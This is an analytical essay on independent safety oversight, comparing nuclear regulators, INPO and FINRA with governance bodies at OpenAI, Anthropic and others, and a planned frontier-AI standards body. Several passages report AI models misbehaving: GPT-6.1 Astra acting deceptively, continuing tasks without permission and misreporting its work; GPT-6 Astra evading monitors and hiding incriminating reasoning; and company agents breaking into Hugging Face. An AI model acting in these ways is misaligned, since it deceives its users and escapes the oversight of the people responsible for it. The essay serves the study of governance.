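The NRC had lost much of its protection from presidential control before the Court ruled. In February 2025 an executive order required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, who said the president had given no cause. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics fear the ruling could now be used against the NRC.

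Another order, issued in May 2025, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces this deadline by limiting the fees that the NRC can recover (POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026)). Suppose that a review costs $500,000 a month and that in the eighteenth month an engineer asks for two more months to check a calculation. The NRC may have to find $1 million elsewhere. It could instead refuse the application on time, but the same order directs it to encourage new nuclear power (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). Congress had taken that duty away from the safety regulator when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

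The NRC has also proposed to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, though officials told Nilsen that resident inspectors would not be affected. At a Senate hearing, its chair, Ho Nieh, estimated the savings in oversight at about $9 million and 40 full-time posts (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). Commissioner Bradley Crowell worried that the NRC was meeting its deadlines because it had been reviewing roughly one application at a time, and that it would struggle when several arrived together.

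Supporters think the NRC is finally correcting its slowness. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees it, said that the NRC had recently renewed a reactor's licence in nearly half the time, and at nearly half the cost, that was normal two years earlier (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*). Nieh argues that independence does not mean isolation and that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The NRC was surely wasting some of the time it has since saved.

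Two senior Democrats on the appropriations committees, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision at once. In a letter of 18 September published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for the safety analysis behind the changes and for every formal disagreement filed by the NRC's staff. The second request is a good one because engineers who object in writing leave evidence that a later Congress can check. If nobody objected to so many changes, that would be a reason to ask whether staff felt free to object. Nobody has shown that American reactors have become less safe, but the commissioners now have less time, less inspection to draw on and less job security, which makes it harder for them to resist a bad decision.

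### Judging independence from the founding documents

A reader of a statute, charter or contract can ask:

1. Can the overseers enter, read records and interview employees without the firm's permission?
2. Must the firm report dangerous findings that nobody has asked about?
3. Who can delay or redact a report, on what grounds, and may the overseers say so publicly?
4. Who protects an employee who speaks to them, and what can that protector do?
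5. Can a firm choose its overseer, replace it or reduce its income after an unwelcome decision?
6. Does the overseer lose money if it takes longer or refuses more often?
7. Who can dismiss a member, and must they prove misconduct?
8. How soon may members and staff go to work for a firm they oversaw?

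## Oversight inside AI companies

Some AI companies have set up internal bodies to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Such a body can see more than an outside regulator, and a company can create one without waiting for a law. But the company, or people close to it, usually chooses the members and controls what they are told. The British nuclear industry has long used internal safety committees, under rules that partly make up for these weaknesses.

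### Britain's nuclear safety committees

A company needs a licence to operate a nuclear site in Britain, and condition 13 of the licence requires it to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer safety matters to it for advice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, explains that at least one member who is independent of the company's operation must attend every meeting. The committee may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, so a manager can't collect approvals by contacting sympathetic members individually.

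The committee has no power to stop work, but a company that intends to reject its advice must notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as soon as practicable and give reasons. The company must also send the ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and copies of any papers the ONR specifies. Independent members can therefore expect the regulator to read about their objections even when they are overruled.

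The regulator must also approve changes to the committee's terms of reference. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2026) assessed a request for such a change from the company behind Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset. The request also covered the company's arrangements for getting advice on urgent safety proposals.

A company can lawfully overrule its committee, but if an accident follows, the ONR will already have the company's reasons on file. This restrains the company with little added burden, even if the independent members are a small minority. But it depends on a regulator that understands the records and can act on them.

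### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a profit-making subsidiary that capped investors' returns and gave them no vote. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and its directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal power to do so. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter making this threat, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Many employees also hoped to sell shares in a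 planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss an executive, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already held rights to much of its technology, so staff who moved there could have continued the same research without a nonprofit overseeing them. If the directors had stood by their decision, the nonprofit might have lost control of the technology.

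The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The directors never said that a particular model was unsafe, and they gave the staff almost no explanation. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had prompted the decision, not worries about product safety. Employees might have sided with the board if they had seen an alarming test result. Still, a board that wants to halt a valuable product evidently needs to persuade the people who make it, and it should prepare its evidence before it acts.

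### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was thus helping to review his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the committee and the full board now had the power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Fortune (2025) wrote that people saw Altman's departure as giving the committee more independence.

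By then OpenAI wanted to turn its subsidiary into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Fortune reported that the plan needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees joined a public campaign against it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to.

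OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025, on conditions recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, and a contract is supposed to give it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the model falls within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. Its chairman can't be a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees.

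On paper, these powers are far stronger than those of a British nuclear committee. The ban on considering shareholders' interests removes the firm's gain, *G*, from the earlier formula for a firm's decision to release early, *G* > *p* × *s* × *H*. In practice, a director who believes that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals will count a lost lead as a loss to the mission, which puts some of *G* back.

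The foundation's wealth creates a second difficulty. It owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 5 per cent, the foundation would lose

0.05 × $200 billion = $10 billion,

which is ten times the $1 billion that it planned to spend, at a minimum, in a year. The members of the committee are supposed to ignore this when they judge a model. However, the same foundation intends to pay for medical research and other good works out of those shares, so a sincere director could feel the loss without being greedy.

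### What the attorneys general can see

The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the foundation's expense. Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. Delaware has a similar agreement, under which its attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)).

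These terms do more to protect the committee's existence than to reveal its work. OpenAI must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but has no express duty to report that the committee objected to a release or that the company disagreed. The attorney general could ask about such disputes at a quarterly meeting but would first have to know there was something to ask about, whereas British inspectors receive the record without asking.

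In an interview published by Fortune in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its powers, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On other occasions, its requests for more data had delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

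This is the best available evidence that the committee restrains the company to some degree. The degree is hard to judge because Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain relates it, doesn't explain why the committee asked for the delays. A company may never resist its overseers because it respects them, or because they ask for little that it minds giving.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. Without staff, the members depend on briefings from the managers whose work they are judging. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The foundation could therefore demand engineers for the committee if it has none. The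 foundation's chairman, Bret Taylor, seemed to describe a narrower role for it when he testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

### OpenAI's directors in 2026

Taylor chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, and until September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of the foundation's directors would be voting on themselves and their colleagues. OpenAI must give directors who sit on both boards annual training in the duties they owe to each. Training may help them understand the two roles, but the conflict of interest would remain.

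David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, also joined both boards in July 2026, as OpenAI considered a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are prominent enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

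In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation says that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee. If its other members have not changed since late 2025, the committee now looks like this:

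| Member | Background | Votes on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chairman | Professor of machine learning | No |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

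The memorandum contains no voting rule for the committee. If the committee decides by majority, the two members with no seat on the company's board can't halt a release unless one of the others agrees. OpenAI could let those two halt a release on their own, without replacing anybody, by making two votes enough for a halt.

Christiano's appointment may also have fulfilled OpenAI's promise to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on the foundation's board. He clearly meets Delaware's version of this condition. California's version refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed it in 2025. On that reading, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the company's board, which would have done more to separate the two boards.

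Christiano is an unusually blunt choice for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of irreversibly losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI. He asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but his own committee is difficult to judge by that standard.

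### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders less direct power, through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects some of the directors who can approve or refuse a model, but it can't do so itself. It holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but let it choose a growing number of the seven directors, and eventually most of them. In 2024 the trustees chose Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, and in 2025 they chose Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix.

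UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four trustees and one vacant seat as of October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a foreign policy institute, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs, a Harvard professor, is the first physicist to serve as a trustee. Trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in Anthropic, and elect their own successors, so the company's managers can't simply replace a trustee who opposes them. None of the four is mainly known for AI safety research. Choosing directors requires less of that expertise than judging a model would, but trustees who can't assess a safety decision will struggle to tell whether their directors are making good ones.

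The trustees' power also takes effect slowly. They can choose a more cautious director at the next election, but a release planned before then will go ahead unless the current directors stop it.

Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called this a failsafe, because the arrangement was experimental and might turn out badly. That is a fair reason to allow amendments, but it also means that the investors whose power the trust is meant to balance could remove that check if enough of them agreed.

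A stock market listing changes who those investors are. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration for one in June 2026, and UA.News reports that the founders may receive shares with extra votes. Suppose that founders own 10 of every 100 shares and that changing the trust takes 75 per cent of the votes. With one vote per share, outside investors could make the change against the founders' wishes, since they would have 90 per cent. Now give each founder's share ten votes. The founders have 100 votes out of 190, or 53 per cent, so nobody can change the trust without them. But the founders themselves would now need only

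0.75 × 190 − 100 = 42.5

of the other 90 votes, or 47 per cent of them, compared with 72 per cent under equal voting. Extra votes would thus protect the trust from the stock market and make it depend more on the founders. Critics of the listing complain that future shareholders would have too little influence over strategy. For the trust's purposes that is an advantage, provided the founders go on wanting to be restrained.

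### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft shared a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, which was supposed to approve powerful new models before their release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed it.

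OpenAI's directors seem to have heard about the test by accident. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

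The joint board was formally a multi-party design, but both parties wanted customers to have GPT-4, so neither had much reason to punish the other for starting early. Microsoft could also run the model without a code or signature from the board, so a busy team might forget or ignore the rule requiring the board's consent. A better arrangement would keep a new model off the servers that customers use until somebody outside the product team released it.

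### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought their company in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without their getting it. DeepMind has internal safety councils, but its managers run them and Google can overrule them. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI. Employees objected to one of the members, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

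Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholders' votes at Meta, so the board of directors can restrain him only if he allows it. Meta funds, through a trust, an independent Oversight Board that can overturn the company's decisions about posts on its social networks. The Oversight Board has no such power over the release of AI models, but its existence suggests that Meta can set up an independent body when it wants to.

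A benefit corporation's legal duty to consider the public good gives little protection against an owner who can remove it by filing a form. Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

### Two decisions in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the pledge in the February 2026 version, under which it would hold back on its own only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would lead the field. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

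Under the earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had to be consulted on the change but could not block it. Their advice does not appear to be public. If a rule like the British one had applied to Anthropic, a regulator would at least know whether the trustees had objected.

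The pledge to pause failed when pausing would have hurt the company, which is the only situation where such a pledge is needed. But the pledge was also flawed, because one company's pause does little for safety unless it persuades rivals to pause too or produces better safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's mistake was probably to promise unconditionally what it would do only under some conditions. Stating those conditions in 2023 would have made the policy less reassuring but more useful.

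OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it in September after the company's researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

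Training had made GPT-6.1 Astra less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Customers would have liked this persistence, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh it against the risk of unauthorised actions. The company gave up a product it could have sold, just before a conference where it usually announces new ones. It has since unveiled a newer Astra model.

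The published accounts credit OpenAI's safety staff and managers and do not mention the foundation's committee. The committee may have taken part without saying so, or it may have influenced the managers without acting, if they expected it to refuse. Outsiders cannot confirm either, so the case is firm evidence only that OpenAI's managers can restrain themselves. They had strong reasons to do so that autumn, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

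An earlier release that year raised a better question for the committee, which was how much monitoring ability to give up for a better-behaved model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the first GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the company can monitor the model less reliably than its predecessor. The model is better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model, and judged the release acceptable. The overview does not record whether the committee made or approved that judgement.

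In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new process that requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the foundation's committee. This wording is loose for a committee with a right of approval, and OpenAI could clarify whether the committee must approve each public release.

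### Whether such bodies last

Many scholars doubt that a company can bind itself for long. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a process called *amoral drift*. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it turns down profitable but harmful business, and a bidder who would accept that business offers $110. Someone who owns 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and such a small holding rarely decides whether the bid succeeds. Even shareholders who dislike the harm may therefore sell, and the company passes to an owner who doesn't mind it.

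*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI company needs a great deal of money, scarce engineers and huge numbers of chips, so investors, staff and chip suppliers can push it in this direction without buying it, by threatening to go elsewhere. OpenAI's directors faced such a threat in 2023.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company, argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that it rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little time for care in daily work (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He thinks that OpenAI waits for problems to emerge before fixing them, and that AI companies need the kind of redundancy that nuclear plants and airports have (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee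 says company’s safety culture is broken*). If he is right, a committee that reviews finished models would review them too late to change how engineers built them. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

OpenAI can point out that its formal safeguards are stronger in some ways than in early 2024, when its safety committee did not exist. Drift alone would not predict the appointment of a director who thinks the company is taking unacceptable risks. It also would not predict the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, unless managers expected that releasing it would cost more than it earned. Both companies can also argue that a developer without revenue would have no frontier models to handle carefully.

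Arrangements changed most easily when a company or its owner could change them alone. Musk dropped xAI's public purpose and Anthropic rewrote its pledge without needing any outsider's consent. Two attorneys general could have objected if OpenAI's nonprofit had lost control of the company. The nonprofit kept control, and even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. The new agreement has been tested for only a year, and a stock market listing will test it harder. But the comparison suggests that a company that wants to be restrained should begin with commitments it can't change alone. OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to add the British reporting rule to their agreements, which would require it to send them a record of every safety committee meeting within 14 days and give them its reasons whenever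 it intended to reject the committee's advice.

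## Oversight by an industry body

A company finds it harder to break a promise to its competitors than one to itself, because the competitors can object. Firms sometimes make use of this by setting up a *self-regulatory organisation*, which they fund and which makes and enforces rules for them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for frontier AI. They have modelled it on the body that polices American stockbrokers, but the most successful example is probably in nuclear power.

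### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. Nobody made sure that operators of similar plants learned of it. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

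President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, and many of his staff also came from Admiral Rickover's naval nuclear programme.

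About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. Some work for INPO and others are on loan from other companies' plants. They watch the operators and repair crews at work, and compare what they see with the best practice in the industry, which is stricter than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year the companies' chief executives meet in private, and INPO's head shows everyone's grades on a screen. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the embarrassment of a bad grade was one of INPO's main sources of power. Showing the grades also alerts chief executives to problems they might never hear about from their engineers.

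The companies also face financial pressure. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also required the owners of all large reactors to share the cost if an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Each owner's share can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

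Peer pressure did not always work. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then told the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chairman and president left within months. In Rees's account, the NRC was the "gorilla in the closet". INPO could persuade most companies without mentioning the regulator, but they all knew it could intervene.

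A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience, so nobody can measure INPO's share. INPO's inspectors failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse that workers found in 2002.

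INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly to its inspectors. NRC staff can read them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO documents from a campaign group. People who live near a plant therefore can't find out what grade INPO gave it, and have to trust the NRC to act on a bad one.

### When rivals will police each other

Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which at first had no penalties or outside inspectors. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore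 oil, but warned that the industry's main trade association was unsuited to running it because the association also lobbied, a job INPO leaves to a separate organisation.

INPO had three advantages:

- *Shared harm*: an accident at one plant would hurt every company, through stricter rules, lost public support and the shared insurance bill.
- *No competition on safety*: most of the companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor.
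- *A regulator behind it*: the NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO.

The first two affect whether a firm wants its rivals to be safe. Suppose that a rival's accident would cost the firm *R* in new restrictions and lost trust, but would bring it customers worth *W*. If joint inspections reduce the chance of such an accident by *d* and cost the firm *c*, they are worth paying for when

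*d* × (*R* − *W*) > *c*.

If an electricity company would lose $400 million from another company's accident and gain no customers, inspections that cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point are worth $4 million a year to it. It should therefore be willing to pay $2 million a year for them. But if *W* is greater than *R*, a firm that cares only about profit gains when its rival has an accident.

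Competition on price may do less harm than competition on safety. In the late 1990s many American reactors began selling power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at these plants, and improved on some measures. Their owners would still have shared the harm from an accident, and they lost money when a reactor shut down unexpectedly.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, funded mostly by its members' fees, that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor dates from a law of 1938. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, which in effect delegates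 the oversight of brokers to it.

A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't escape a strict ruling by resigning. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and other failures. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator would probably also need a government body to confirm its most severe penalties.

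On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it. A thin majority protects the public less than it seems to. If a board has seven public governors and six from the industry, the industry wins when its six vote together and persuade one public governor. A founder who expects some drift toward the industry should want a larger public majority, and should keep the industry from choosing the public governors.

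Critics have accused FINRA and its predecessor of being too lenient. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had once sat on the predecessor's board. FINRA argued that most of the fraud took place in a part of his business it had no authority over, but its own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over it, 44 per cent were working at another firm within a year. FINRA publishes the records but lets many of these advisers remain in the business.

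### From Hassabis's proposal to the White House

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. The body would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class", and exempt models that scored lower. It would test for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The tests would be updated perhaps every three months, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

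Review would be voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release, and compulsory later. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of independent members on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late to cover early internal use, such as that of Mythos Preview.

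The White House was already considering a similar plan. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that the new regulator would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal, which republished the story, nobody had settled what the regulator would test or who would pay for it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's version.

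The White House plan then stalled. The published explanations rest on unnamed sources and don't quite agree. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to another account, the plan stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both may be true, since the two men's objections might have made officials hesitate.

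### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies had been working on their own body since July. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Altman had said the leading laboratories would have to build one even without government support, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

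Almost everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously to one publication. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight, and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A fuller summary of the same reporting, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four planned tasks:

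1. Support tests by outsiders before a model's release.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Decide how laboratories should carry out the safety commitments they have already made.
4. Certify independent auditors.

These would be useful even if SAFA never blocked a model. For example, if three companies report incidents in the same form, an engineer at one can learn from a failure at another, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do.

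The planners have not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but part of the working group thinks it lacks the resources to do enough. Membership is also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Without the power to fine or expel members, it would resemble early Responsible Care more than FINRA.

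The working group has reportedly considered several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science; Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people, and others may no longer be under consideration.

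Barnes and Christiano know the technical risks as well as almost anyone, but METR already has evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. If they kept those posts while working for or advising SAFA, the same few people would help to write the standard, inspect the companies and approve a model, so a mistaken assumption could pass all three checks. SAFA could avoid this by requiring its senior staff and advisers to give up any role at member companies or their evaluators.

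By early December 2026 the companies had not announced that SAFA had opened. Hassabis had stepped back from running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed AI principles that King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles hold developers partly responsible for foreseeable harm, but their drafters did not design them as a basis for regulation.

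### Five unresolved questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom used to advise American government agencies on AI, think that a body modelled on FINRA could work. They wrote in July, when the body would still have had the SEC above it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they raise five questions that its founders would have to answer:

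- *Independence*: how can the body take the industry's money without serving its interests? They compare the danger to that of credit ratings paid for by borrowers. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public members of a board acquire conflicts of interest and stop putting the public first.
- *National security*: who may see the results? A test that reveals a new way to attack a power grid is itself a secret worth stealing, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies.
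- *Legitimacy*: why should other countries accept an American body paid for by American companies? The public may also distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- *Access and talent*: can the body demand a model, or must it wait for a developer's permission? And can it hire enough people who know how to test one, when most of them work for the industry?
- *Measurement*: what does passing a test prove? Models outgrow tests and change after taking them, and researchers often don't report how uncertain their results are.

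FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, is only a partial model for overseeing a dangerous technology. It can demand a broker's records, and public members hold a majority on its board. But its examiners seldom see information of military value to another country, so FINRA doesn't show how an industry body could protect such information.

The proposal would assign writing safety standards, building shared testing equipment and evaluating models to different organisations with different sources of money. AI companies would pay for the equipment, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already develops AI benchmarks, but none of their money would fund the writing of standards.

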